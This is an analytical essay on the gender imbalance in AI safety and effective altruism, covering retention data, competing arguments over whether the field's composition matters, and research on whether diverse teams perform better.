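Senior people will be more male as a group than junior people if they joined when fewer women were entering the field. AE Studio's survey contains a hint of this. Alignment researchers with less than six months' experience included about five men per woman, compared with nine among all alignment researchers surveyed, but this subgroup was small and AE Studio saw no major differences by experience overall. Networks could also contribute. When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered trusted experts' opinions of them, and those experts may have known more men.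 Separating these explanations would require comparing men and women who entered in the same year.

Women hold 13% of executive posts at AI companies, roughly 15 percentage points below their share at comparable companies outside AI, according to HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds*. The general shortage of women executives in business therefore does not fully explain their low share at AI companies. Many AI companies are young, though, and their founders may still hold most of the top jobs.

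### Who stays

Attrition can cause a large imbalance only if women leave much faster than men. For a group that was 20% women at entry to become 9% women, women would have to be two-fifths as likely as men to stay.

Studies of academic careers have found much smaller differences. *Gender Disparities in Science?* (2017) followed the publications of about 326,000 male and 85,000 female computer scientists. One year after their first publication, 40% of the men and 47% of the women had stopped publishing. Of those who remained, 8% of the men and 9% of the women stopped in the second year. The first-year difference would reduce women's share of a group from 20% to about 18%. That difference may not reflect women leaving computer science, since a computer scientist who joins a company may never publish again.

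Women's weaker publication records do not fully explain such gaps. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) compared men and women with similar productivity, collaborators and prestige. Among those who started between 2000 and 2004, the predicted risk of leaving within three years was over 20% for women and 15% for men. The gap was about two percentage points for those who started between 2005 and 2009. Psychology has many women, so being outnumbered cannot be the only reason women leave research.

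Nobody seems to have published retention rates in AI safety by gender. MATS reported that 78% of the 72 former fellows who answered a 2024 survey were working on alignment, but only 46% of those invited had responded. If none of the others were working on alignment, the share among everyone invited would be 36%. MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It could compare retention among the 194 men and 77 women who passed in the last four rounds, but with so few women, a difference of less than about ten percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

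Effective altruism has more data, though they are ambiguous. In both the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys, the share of women was higher among recent joiners than among people who had joined long ago. Either the movement has become better at recruiting women, or women leave sooner than men. Suppose 30% of recruits are women every year, and 10% of men and 12% of women leave each year. After eight years, women would make up only 26% of a given year's remaining recruits, so a survey would find a higher share of women among newer members even though recruitment had not changed.

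Changes in recruitment could account for much of the pattern. In the 2014 survey, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but fewer than 10% had in 2024. If women make up 12% of recruits from LessWrong, as they do of its users, and 30% of other recruits, a fall in LessWrong's share of recruits from 39% to 7% would raise women's share from 23% to 29%. Women were also more likely than men to have heard of the movement from someone they knew (about 25% versus 15%) and less likely to have found it through Astral Codex Ten.

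The EA Survey's team said it would examine whether women leave at a higher rate than men, but does not appear to have published the result. It could check whether the share of women among people who joined in a given year, such as 2018, falls from one survey to the next. It could also track individual respondents, as it did when studying political views.

When the survey asked people in 2024 how satisfied they were with the community, men averaged 7.24 out of 10 and everyone else averaged 6.88. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the average man was more satisfied than roughly 58% of the others. That is a modest difference between individuals, but it is slightly larger than the fall in average satisfaction from 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 in *EA Survey 2022*, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement.

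Newer members are happier than older ones and more likely to be women, which should raise women's average happiness. The gender gap would therefore probably be slightly wider among people who joined at the same time. When asked how likely they were to still be involved in three years, men averaged 5.58 on a seven-point scale and everyone else averaged 5.41. White and non-white respondents gave almost identical answers to both questions, so these results don't suggest that attrition explains the movement's racial makeup. But people who had already left were unlikely to take the survey, so the unhappiest members of any group may be missing.

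*Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* found that women were less likely than men to return to effective altruism events in London, and much less likely to attend socials and strategy meetings. People make friends at socials and take on responsibility at strategy meetings, so women who skipped both may have had fewer reasons to stay.

*Why do EA events attract more men than women?* describes two focus groups that an organiser in London held in 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. Both groups mentioned the time that events took and the fear of not being clever or well-informed enough, but the women stressed time more. The women had occasionally experienced sexual harassment and disliked hearing anti-feminist views at events, but said this had little effect on whether they attended. But all three women were regulars, and women who had stopped coming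 might have given different reasons.

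## Four views on whether composition matters

People in and around AI safety take four views on whether the scarcity of women in the field is a problem, which is a separate question from why they are scarce. Some think the field loses able people it cannot spare. Some expect a more varied field to do better research. Others object to a narrow group making decisions that affect everyone. Sceptics doubt these claims and want to judge researchers only by their work. One person can hold several of these views, but they call for different remedies. Making sure nobody feels unwelcome could be enough if the aim is only to attract more talent, but representing the public would also require sharing power.

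### Lost talent

The talent argument does not depend on whether women do research differently from men:

1. AI safety has fewer able people than it needs.
2. Some able people, especially women, stay away or leave because they feel unwelcome.
3. Making them welcome costs less than finding equally able people elsewhere.

If all three claims are true, the field should become more welcoming even if gender has no effect on anyone's ideas. The argument therefore appeals to people who worry about AI risk but have no interest in diversity for its own sake.

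Opponents mostly dispute the shortage. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers. One person who studies hiring in the field estimated that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025.

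When places are this scarce, extra applicants help only a little. Suppose another 800 women had applied to MATS in summer 2026, bringing the number of women about level with the number of men, and that they were as able as the existing applicants. If ability follows a bell curve and MATS could measure it perfectly, the average ability of the 126 successful applicants would have risen by about an eighth of a standard deviation. MATS can't measure it perfectly, so the real gain would be smaller.

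The argument is much stronger for senior researchers. Each of them can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations look for people who can set their own research agenda and work unsupervised. If a senior researcher who supervises four people leaves and nobody can replace her, the field loses her work and four junior places. The shortage may also get worse, because organisations expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, partly because experienced engineers notice when AI tools write bad code and beginners often don't. These are impressions from 23 interviews.

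For senior people, the argument assumes that experienced women leave, or fail to advance, because they feel unwelcome. The evidence for this is weak because there are no retention rates by gender, only what are mostly personal accounts. One woman who had done AI safety research full-time for five years wrote on the EA Forum that, during one period, all the senior people she approached for mentorship seemed to want a date instead. Most were respectful, but they avoided her after she turned them down, which she said had serious consequences for her career. Losing a mentor is especially damaging in this field because, according to MATS Research, employers learn more from a trusted colleague's endorsement than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

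Driving away juniors could eventually reduce the supply of senior people too. But as long as good applicants outnumber places, someone else will take the junior post and gain the experience. The field then loses only if the woman who left would have become a better senior researcher than the person who replaced her.

People can also feel unwelcome because of what they want to study. The three researchers who wrote *Abstracted Away* (2026) felt alienated in computational AI research and looked for a place where others would treat their concerns as respectable subjects. They found one among critical scholars of technology at Stanford's Graduate School of Education and kept doing research. Whether AI safety lost anything depends on whether their questions belong in the field, which the talent argument can't settle.

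The shortage extends beyond technical skills. For policy jobs, MATS Research identified experience in government as the main gap, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for reaching beyond the technical community focused on existential risk. Recruiting former civil servants might also bring in more women, but the argument for recruiting them doesn't depend on that.

### Better research

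Some people make the stronger claim that diversity improves the research itself. In *Announcing Athena*, Short (2023) introduced a mentorship programme for women in alignment and argued that a diverse group would find more comprehensive solutions because it would consider more perspectives. The reasoning is that people who have led different lives notice different problems and make different mistakes, so if they listen to each other, they should have more ideas and catch more errors.

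Suppose, for example, that three people review a safety plan and each misses 30% of its flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if they share a blind spot that hides 20% of the flaws from all of them, at least 20% will get through. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help, while one who misses 30% of flaws independently of the others would cut the share of flaws missed to about 6%.

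This calculation doesn't require the fourth reviewer to be a woman. She would help only if her blind spots differed from the men's, and opponents doubt that gender makes such a difference in alignment. Short had cited a magazine article about male researchers who neglected women's needs when studying drugs and seat belts. A critic on the EA Forum replied that AIs are neither male nor female, so a better understanding of women would not help much with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Another reader answered that half the people AI affects will be women, and that a mostly male field might overlook problems that matter more to women.

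The researcher who had struggled to find a mentor took a position between these two. She thought that varied backgrounds made no difference in fundamental work such as interpretability or decision theory, but could help a great deal in applied work, such as testing deployed models or training them on feedback from people who disagree with each other.

The most serious blind spots may be assumptions that everyone in the field shares. The ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the field's culture back to cybernetics and transhumanism. In Asterisk, Ozy Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cost lives. Both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. People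 who mostly talk to others with the same outlook may not notice that these assumptions are controversial. A woman who joined the field through LessWrong might miss this too, while an outsider would notice it.

For this reason, some people would rather mix disciplines. In November 2023, a workshop at Stanford brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Mixing disciplines may also bring in more women, who are more common in psychology and biology than in computer science, but an organisation that wants psychologists can recruit them directly.

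### Representation

The representation argument is about who has power, so it could be right even if a narrow group did excellent research:

1. AI safety work influences which risks companies and governments act on, and whose values AI systems follow.
2. People's interests and values conflict, so no choice serves everyone equally well.
3. A narrow group tends to overlook people unlike its own members.
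4. Bringing in people from other groups would correct this.

Opponents most often reject the last claim. Some also deny that the field chooses between groups, because preventing human extinction would benefit everyone. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues that it does. Because people's interests conflict, aligning AI with "humans in general" seems impossible. People also form factions with shifting loyalties, which probably makes the conflicts too complicated for an AI that tries to infer what its users want.

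#### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four related ideologies. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that people such as Bostrom belonged to so many of these movements that listing them each time had become unmanageable.

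*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises their argument that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. It says that racism, sexism and class prejudice remain widespread among the people who want to build AGI, and that they use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru described the founding of OpenAI as "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". She also argued that concern for the far future suits billionaires because it lets them treat discrimination in their own factories as a small matter.

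Brennan's Asterisk essay objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Effective altruists can worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object that the critique ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They called the critique a conspiracy theory in an essay, and criticized the acronym again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

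The movements do overlap, but an idea's origins don't show what its supporters believe today. The critique is also more about ideas than demographics. If half of all alignment researchers were women but all the researchers were longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future), Gebru and Torres would have much the same complaint.

Torres's own history is better evidence that a narrow circle can limit what people think. Torres used to be a longtermist, and told Truthdig that reading scholars who were not white men had made the movement's vision of the future look impoverished. Torres also cited weaknesses in the philosophical arguments and the history of utopian movements that turned violent as reasons for leaving. Torres found the new perspectives in books, not by working with a more diverse group.

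#### Cremer and Kemp on existential-risk studies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related case in *Democratising Risk* (2021) without relying on the history of eugenics. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated existential-risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They said this approach combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism, and that few people in the world share its values. They wanted a wider range of people and ideas in the field and more democratic control over its proposals.

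The obvious reply is that people don't need unusual values to want to avoid extinction. Brennan makes a similar point in Asterisk, replying to Torres that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it long before 2100, so the danger is to people already alive. This is a good reply about extinction, but existential risk also includes futures in which humanity survives and achieves much less than it could have. People with different values will disagree about which futures those are.

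#### Lazar and Nelson on the meaning of safety

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal Science. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach. He and Nelson wanted researchers to study AI as part of the social systems in which people build and use it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes the article's warning that unchecked digital technologies serve "power and profit at the expense of human rights".

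Yudkowsky told Albergotti that making bank loans fair and preventing AI from killing everyone were different problems that needed different names. He suspected that researchers on bias wanted to broaden the term "AI safety" to end work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks from AI, wanted people to name the specific risk they meant. Albergotti feared that a broad definition would drag safety into partisan fights. Nelson replied that academics and technology companies had used a broad definition from the start, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it.

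Using separate names would be harmless if each problem got its own money and rules, but *Whose Safety?* gives a reason to doubt that this will happen. AI companies' safety frameworks specify which dangerous capabilities require added safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but don't require safeguards against racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

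For the same paper, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. This count is partly circular. Each paper could have only one label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always count as ethics. Only three of 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms, a result less affected by this problem. Both counts concern what researchers study, so they can't show whether a more diverse group would have studied something else.

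#### Does resemblance guarantee representation?

Someone who accepts all these critiques may still doubt that different hiring is the answer. Political theorists distinguish descriptive representation, in which decision-makers have similar backgrounds to the people they decide for, from substantive representation, in which they act in those people's interests. A woman can disagree with most other women, and a rich immigrant may have little in common with a poor one.

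Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men in the general public want governments to put job losses ahead of extinction risk. In AI safety, which attracts people who worry about extinction, perhaps only 30% of women and 20% of men agree. If the field is 10% women, 21% of its members would put job losses first. If it is half women, 25% would, which is still far below the public's 65%.

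However, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that descriptive representation, in which representatives resemble the people they represent, is most useful when a group distrusts those in power or has not worked out what it wants on an issue. Shared experience can then help representatives respond to questions that nobody had asked when they took office, and AI raises many such questions.

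But the kind of resemblance that matters depends on the question. Gebru cites the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. More women with American doctorates would not obviously represent those workers. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the Stanford workshop, noted that community advocacy groups are absent from much AI safety work, though it left open what role they should play. An advocacy group might represent people better than a researcher who shares their race or sex, because its members could replace a delegate who ignored them.

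### Judging research on its merits

Sceptics argue that if the field's aim is to make AI safe, employers should choose whoever will contribute most to that aim. A researcher's gender doesn't show whether a proof is correct or an experiment is sound, and they think the evidence that mixed groups do better research is weak. If people in the field think too much alike, sceptics say, employers can look directly for people from other disciplines or with other opinions, which would be more accurate than using gender as a proxy.

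Opponents mainly dispute the assumption that institutions can recognise merit fairly. Scientists had a similar argument in 2023, when 27 co-authors published *In Defense of Merit in Science*, warning that science was in serious danger. Stewart (2023) answered in *Responding To*, a commentary that drew on Māori knowledge and discussed scientific racism.

AI safety's selection methods are also open to this criticism. Applications to MATS poorly predict how mentors later rate the fellows, and MATS's data provide little evidence that the references employers rely on identify better researchers. Someone who wants to select on merit has at least as much reason to object to these practices as to a programme for women.

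Still, if MATS's selection tests predict performance badly, that doesn't make gender a good predictor. The sceptic would instead improve the tests, perhaps by hiding names or giving applicants longer trial projects. That would help able outsiders of either sex, but not people who never apply.

### The dispute over Athena

In November 2023, all four views appeared in the comments on Short's post *Announcing Athena*, which offered women and people of other marginalised genders two months of mentoring, including a week in Oxford. Short wrote that the field's culture could seem unwelcoming, that diverse teams were more innovative and that policymakers would need a diverse range of experts. These are versions of the talent, better-research and representation arguments. The post received two comments on LessWrong, both friendly, and 28 on the EA Forum, many of them about the post's evidence.

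One reader checked the four sources behind Short's main claims. Short had cited a National Geographic article to show that women's involvement "directly correlates" with advances in understanding, but the article didn't contain the word "correlate". A study of an all-female software project had seven participants. A study of a programme for women in science had 74 participants but no control group. The last was a web page that quoted Oxfam without linking to supporting research. The reader said Short could fairly have argued simply that some women like single-sex programmes and that offering one would help with recruitment.

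Several people agreed about the studies but still supported Athena. One proposed a simpler argument, "we need everyone we can get", which would also appeal to people who doubted that gender affected anyone's research. Someone who doubted the intellectual benefits also supported the programme, arguing that male-dominated workplaces exclude women.

Another critic challenged that reason, citing a large review of gender bias in academic science. According to the review, an audit of computer science hiring in the United States and Canada by Stankovic and Aspray (2003) found that women with new doctorates received 0.55 job offers per application and men 0.19. But the women had applied for only six posts each and the men for 25, so the women ended up with fewer offers, 3.3 each compared with almost five for the men. The women may have applied only where they felt confident of success. Someone else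 pointed out that the review had found an advantage for men in two of the six areas it covered, and that the critic had not mentioned sexual harassment.

Short regretted emphasising the papers, which had distracted some readers from the main reasons for the programme. Those reasons came mostly from interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism. Short added that a shortage of large studies did not mean women faced no problems. The project's pitch on the fundraising site Manifund makes the talent argument, listing helping qualified women feel more welcome as the first of its two main goals.

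One commenter found the criticism discouraging. She objected to the long rebuttals and to a suggestion that Short bet on Athena's success, and wrote that as a woman she would not want to start a project in this community. Other users downvoted her comment, which reached a score of −10 at one point, and she later deactivated her account. One critic said they had downvoted it because it treated good evidence and argument as bad if people found them upsetting. The same critic thought that many people with similar doubts kept quiet for fear of being called bigots.

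The critics were right that the studies were weak, but the commenter's reaction is a small piece of evidence for the talent argument. If such scrutiny puts off more women than men, the field's standards of argument conflict with its need for recruits. Gentler wording might reduce the conflict without lowering the standards. One person's reaction can't show how common the problem is.

### The facts in dispute

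Better data could settle much of this disagreement. The talent argument is weak unless experienced women leave sooner than equally experienced men and employers struggle to find strong senior candidates to replace them.

The crucial evidence for the better-research argument would show that mixed groups make fewer mistakes on work resembling alignment, even when their members' disciplines are no more varied than those of other groups. Such evidence would give sceptics a reason to favour mixed groups on merit alone.

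The representation argument depends partly on whether people from under-represented groups would still set different priorities after the same doctorates and fellowships as everyone else. If training and selection remove those differences, hiring people from these groups won't change the field's priorities.

Some people believe the public has a right to a say in decisions about its future, and data showing that a narrow group had decided well would not change their minds.

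## Whether mixed groups do better research

People who argue that diverse groups do better research often cite a mathematical model in which a random team of problem-solvers beats a team of the best ones. Hong and Page (2004) summed up this result as "diversity trumps ability" in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The phrase spread widely, and a brief to the US Supreme Court cited the work in support of diversity in the armed forces. But the model's problem-solvers differ only in how they search for answers, so applying the result to gender or race requires further evidence.

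### A random team against the best individuals

In the model, a problem has many possible solutions, such as designs for an engine, and each has a value. A problem-solver starts from one solution and compares it with a few alternatives given by her search rule. She moves whenever an alternative is better and stops when none is. The solution where she stops is called a local optimum, and it may be far worse than the best solution overall. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until they reach a solution that is a local optimum for every member.

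Weaker individuals can make a stronger team. Suppose six designs are arranged in a circle, so that design 1 follows design 6.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

Three engineers are looking for the best of six designs arranged in a circle. Ann checks the design one place ahead of her, then the one three places ahead of her current position, and repeats, moving whenever the design she checks is better. If she starts at design 1, she moves to design 2, then 5, then 6, which is the best. If she starts at design 4, she stays there, because designs 5 and 1 are both worse. Bob checks three places ahead and then one, and Cat checks three and then two.

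| Engineer | Places checked | Gets stuck at | Average value reached from all six starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, then 3 | Design 4 | 90 |
| Bob | 3, then 1 | Design 4 | 80 |
| Cat | 3, then 2 | Design 5 | 77 |

Ann and Bob are the best individuals, but they get stuck at the same design, so together they average at most 90, no better than Ann alone. Bob and Cat, the two weakest, always reach design 6. When Bob is stuck at design 4, Cat finds design 6 by looking two places ahead, and when Cat is stuck at design 5, Bob finds it by looking one place ahead. A pair picked at random would average at least 93.

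Hong and Page ran the same kind of search on a computer, with 2,000 solutions whose values were random numbers between 0 and 100. Each search rule consisted of three different distances of up to 12 places, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 rules. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individuals averaged 92.6, and teams of ten random individuals averaged 94.5. The best individuals tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in similar places. The random teams' lead grew from 2.0 points to 2.6 when distances could be up to 20 places, and shrank to 0.9 when teams had 20 members instead of ten.

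Individual ability hardly varied in these simulations. In one typical run, the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so a random team gained variety with very little loss of ability. If the best researchers in a field are several times as productive as the average one, picking a team at random would lose much more ability.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four conditions:

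1. Nobody ever moves to a worse solution.
2. The problem is hard enough that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. At every solution except the best one, at least one person in the population can move on.
4. One person is the best individual performer.

Suppose someone draws one team at random from this population, then draws a larger pool and picks its best performers as a second team. By the theorem, the random team will do better for some size of team and pool. This is because a large enough random team will include, for every solution but the best, someone who can improve on it, so the team always finds the best solution. A large enough pool will contain so many copies of the top performer that they fill the second team, which then does no better than that one person, who sometimes fails to find the best solution.

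The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that Hong and Page's result is trivial. She imagines a population of six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will include the best problem-solver more than fifty times, so a team of the "best fifty" from those throws is fifty copies of the same one. The first team wins because it includes everyone, and a real employer with six applicants could not assemble the second. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the exact copies come from the simplified version they proved, and that in a more general version the top performers would be similar but not identical.

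Thompson also found an error in the theorem. The third condition allows someone to switch to a solution of equal value, so a whole team can keep switching without improving. She gives a counterexample with four solutions and three problem-solvers, in which the full team does no better than its best member. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, and its defenders have accepted that it needs such a repair.

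Thompson's third objection is that Hong and Page's simulation shows only that adding randomness can improve a search, which computer scientists have known for decades. When she built teams with the highest possible score on their measure of diversity, these teams did worse than the median random team.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) answer this well in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure compares two rules position by position, so it treats a rule that checks 1, 2 and 3 places ahead as completely different from one that checks 3, 1 and 2, even though both get stuck at the same solutions, as Ann and Bob did. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many different distances a team's members could check between them. Teams chosen to cover as many distances as possible clearly beat random ones, so variety did help. They also repeated the original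 simulation on 1,000 random problems, and the random team won 97.6% of the time.

Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though it credits her discussion of randomness. These replies do not make the theorem sound advice about hiring. Even Barrett (2025), who argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics have dismissed it too quickly, accepts that it does not literally apply in realistic cases. Barrett wants to keep the idea of "baton-passing", in which one person continues from where another got stuck.

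Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit than Thompson did. In the original model, a solution's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values, so a rule that did best on one problem had no advantage on the next, and the "best" individuals were lucky rather than expert. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring solutions more alike, some rules did well on problem after problem. Once neighbouring solutions were similar enough, teams of these experts slightly outperformed random teams. Random teams regained the advantage when everyone had a wider choice of distances to check, while making teams smaller favoured the experts.

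The result therefore depends on whether skill carries over from one problem to the next. In alignment it probably does to some extent, since someone who runs careful experiments on one AI model can usually do so on another. Skill may carry over less well when researchers are choosing which approach to try, because nobody has yet solved alignment and shown which choices are good. The group problem-solving model doesn't show which of these matters more. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that such models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

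### From search rules to people

Hong and Page limited their claim to what they called functional diversity, which is close to cognitive diversity. Gender can matter by this route only if men and women tend to approach problems differently. Suppose the correlation between a team's gender mix and the variety of its methods is 0.3, and the correlation between variety of methods and the quality of the work is 0.1. If gender mix and quality are not connected in any other way, the correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is smaller than either. This favours the sceptics' advice to select people directly for their methods.

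Demographic differences can also make it harder for a group to work together. Hong and Page warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined results from 38,304 teams and found that demographically diverse teams showed more social categorisation, the habit of sorting colleagues into "us" and "them". They had expected this habit to hurt performance and a fuller exchange of information to help it.

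Distrust between subgroups could even be useful. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang (2023) simulated groups of nine whose members could measure a solution's value only roughly. Members accepted results from their own subgroup but rechecked those from outsiders. The rechecking helped most when everyone used similar methods. Such a group explores few solutions, so its main advantage is that several members can measure the same one, which they don't do if they trust each other completely.

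On this account, demographic diversity could help a team even if men and women think exactly the same way. It would help most in a field where everyone thinks alike, and a common complaint about AI safety is that it is such a field. However, Huang's model leaves out the harm that distrust can do, so dividing a group can never hurt it in the model. A research team could also get the benefit without the distrust by asking someone to rerun every important experiment.

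### Collective intelligence and the share of women

Experiments with real people avoid the artificial assumptions of these models. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether some groups are good at tasks in general, as some individuals are. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements and negotiated over scarce resources. Each group then attempted a harder task, which was checkers against a computer in the first study and a design problem modelled on research and development in the second.

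Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Woolley and colleagues combined the results into a single score for collective intelligence, which had a correlation of 0.52 with performance at checkers in the first study. The score correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and more strongly with their average social sensitivity (0.26), measured by how well they could tell what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes. Its correlation with the share of women was 0.23. Some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking, and those in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

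Woolley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so women could not have gravitated towards the better ones, which is an advantage over most research on the subject. But the women in the sample also scored higher on social sensitivity, which seemed to account for most of the link between the share of women and group performance. When they analysed social sensitivity, turn-taking and the share of women together, only social sensitivity was statistically significant, and barely so. A group might therefore do just as well by recruiting socially sensitive men.

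The 0.23 correlation is also imprecise. Judging by its reported significance level, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.38. It also measures the effect of having more women, not of having a more mixed group, so taken at face value it implies that all-women groups would do best. In a field that is about 10% women, this distinction matters little in practice, because recruiting more women would also make most teams more mixed.

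Later research is mixed on how far to trust the finding. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found that groups with more women scored higher and that social perceptiveness explained the link. Two of the original researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. How well the members worked together mattered most, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition.

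Independent researchers have been more sceptical. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the idea that groups with more women do better, but their sample was much smaller than that of Riedl and colleagues, so they could have missed a modest effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this line of research and questioned whether collective intelligence exists as a single general ability.

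All of these groups did short exercises. A research team works together for months and chooses its own problems, and its members usually know the subject well. Social sensitivity may matter more in such a team because resentment has more time to build up, or it may matter less because expertise matters more.

### What 615 reports on teams show

The broadest evidence on teams in real organisations comes from Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports published between 1961 and 2023. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its results. On average, teams with more demographic, job-related or cognitive diversity performed slightly better. All three correlations were below 0.1, the minimum Wallrich and colleagues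 had set for calling an effect substantial.

Squaring the correlation between diversity and performance gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with diversity. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%. The other 99% is associated with factors such as skill, leadership, money and luck.

Earlier meta-analyses had found similarly small effects. In 2012, Van Dijk and colleagues combined 146 studies and reported correlations of −0.02 for demographic diversity, −0.01 for deeper differences such as personality and values, and 0.05 for job-related differences such as people's roles. Only the job-related correlation was clearly different from zero.

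The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that a team above the median on the trait is also above the median in performance, assuming both follow bell curves. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

| Trait of the team | Source | Correlation with performance | Variation explained | Chance of above-median performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic diversity | Van Dijk and colleagues | −0.02 | 0.04% | 49% |
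| Job-related diversity | Van Dijk and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.25% | 52% |
| Any of the three kinds of diversity, upper limit | Wallrich and colleagues | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| Share of women | Woolley and colleagues | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| Average social sensitivity | Woolley and colleagues | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |

A 53% chance instead of 50% would be worth having if it had no drawbacks, and the difference would add up over hundreds of projects. But it would be too small to notice in a single team, so an organisation that expected mixed teams to produce visibly better research would be disappointed.

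An average near zero can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Wallrich and colleagues cite one study in which ethnically diverse US federal agencies performed better and another in which they performed worse. They found that diversity was more helpful when tasks were complex or called for creativity, and in less hierarchical and less collectivist cultures. AI safety research is complex and creative, and most of it takes place in the United States and Britain, so its teams probably have more to gain than the average team. Even so, Wallrich and colleagues found few circumstances in which the correlation was substantial.

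In van Dijk and colleagues' analysis, demographically diverse teams did slightly worse in subjective ratings of their performance (−0.05), but diversity had no clear relationship with objective measures. Raters may have been biased against mixed teams, or the objective data may have been too sparse to show a small effect. AI safety has the same problem because it often relies on mentors' and reviewers' opinions to judge work.

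Wallrich and colleagues conclude that promises of better performance "may not be the strongest arguments to promote diversity initiatives". They add that the moral and legal case for equal opportunity does not depend on how diverse teams perform.

### Author teams and new ideas

Critics of the evidence for Athena had complained about a study with seven participants. Publications offer far larger samples of actual research. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang et al., 2022) examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Compared with all-male or all-female teams of the same size, mixed teams wrote papers that combined earlier work in more unusual ways and received more citations. The advantage was larger for more evenly balanced teams.

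A large sample reduces the role of chance, but it does not show that mixing men and women caused the better papers. Another factor, such as funding, may make teams both more successful and more likely to be mixed. Suppose well-funded laboratories write half of all papers, 80% of their teams are mixed, and 10% of their papers become highly cited. Poorly funded laboratories write the other half, with 50% of teams mixed and 5% of papers highly cited. Within each kind of laboratory, mixed and single-sex teams do equally well. Overall, 8.1% of papers by mixed teams would be highly cited, compared with 6.4% of papers by single-sex teams, so mixed teams would appear about a quarter more successful even though gender made no difference.

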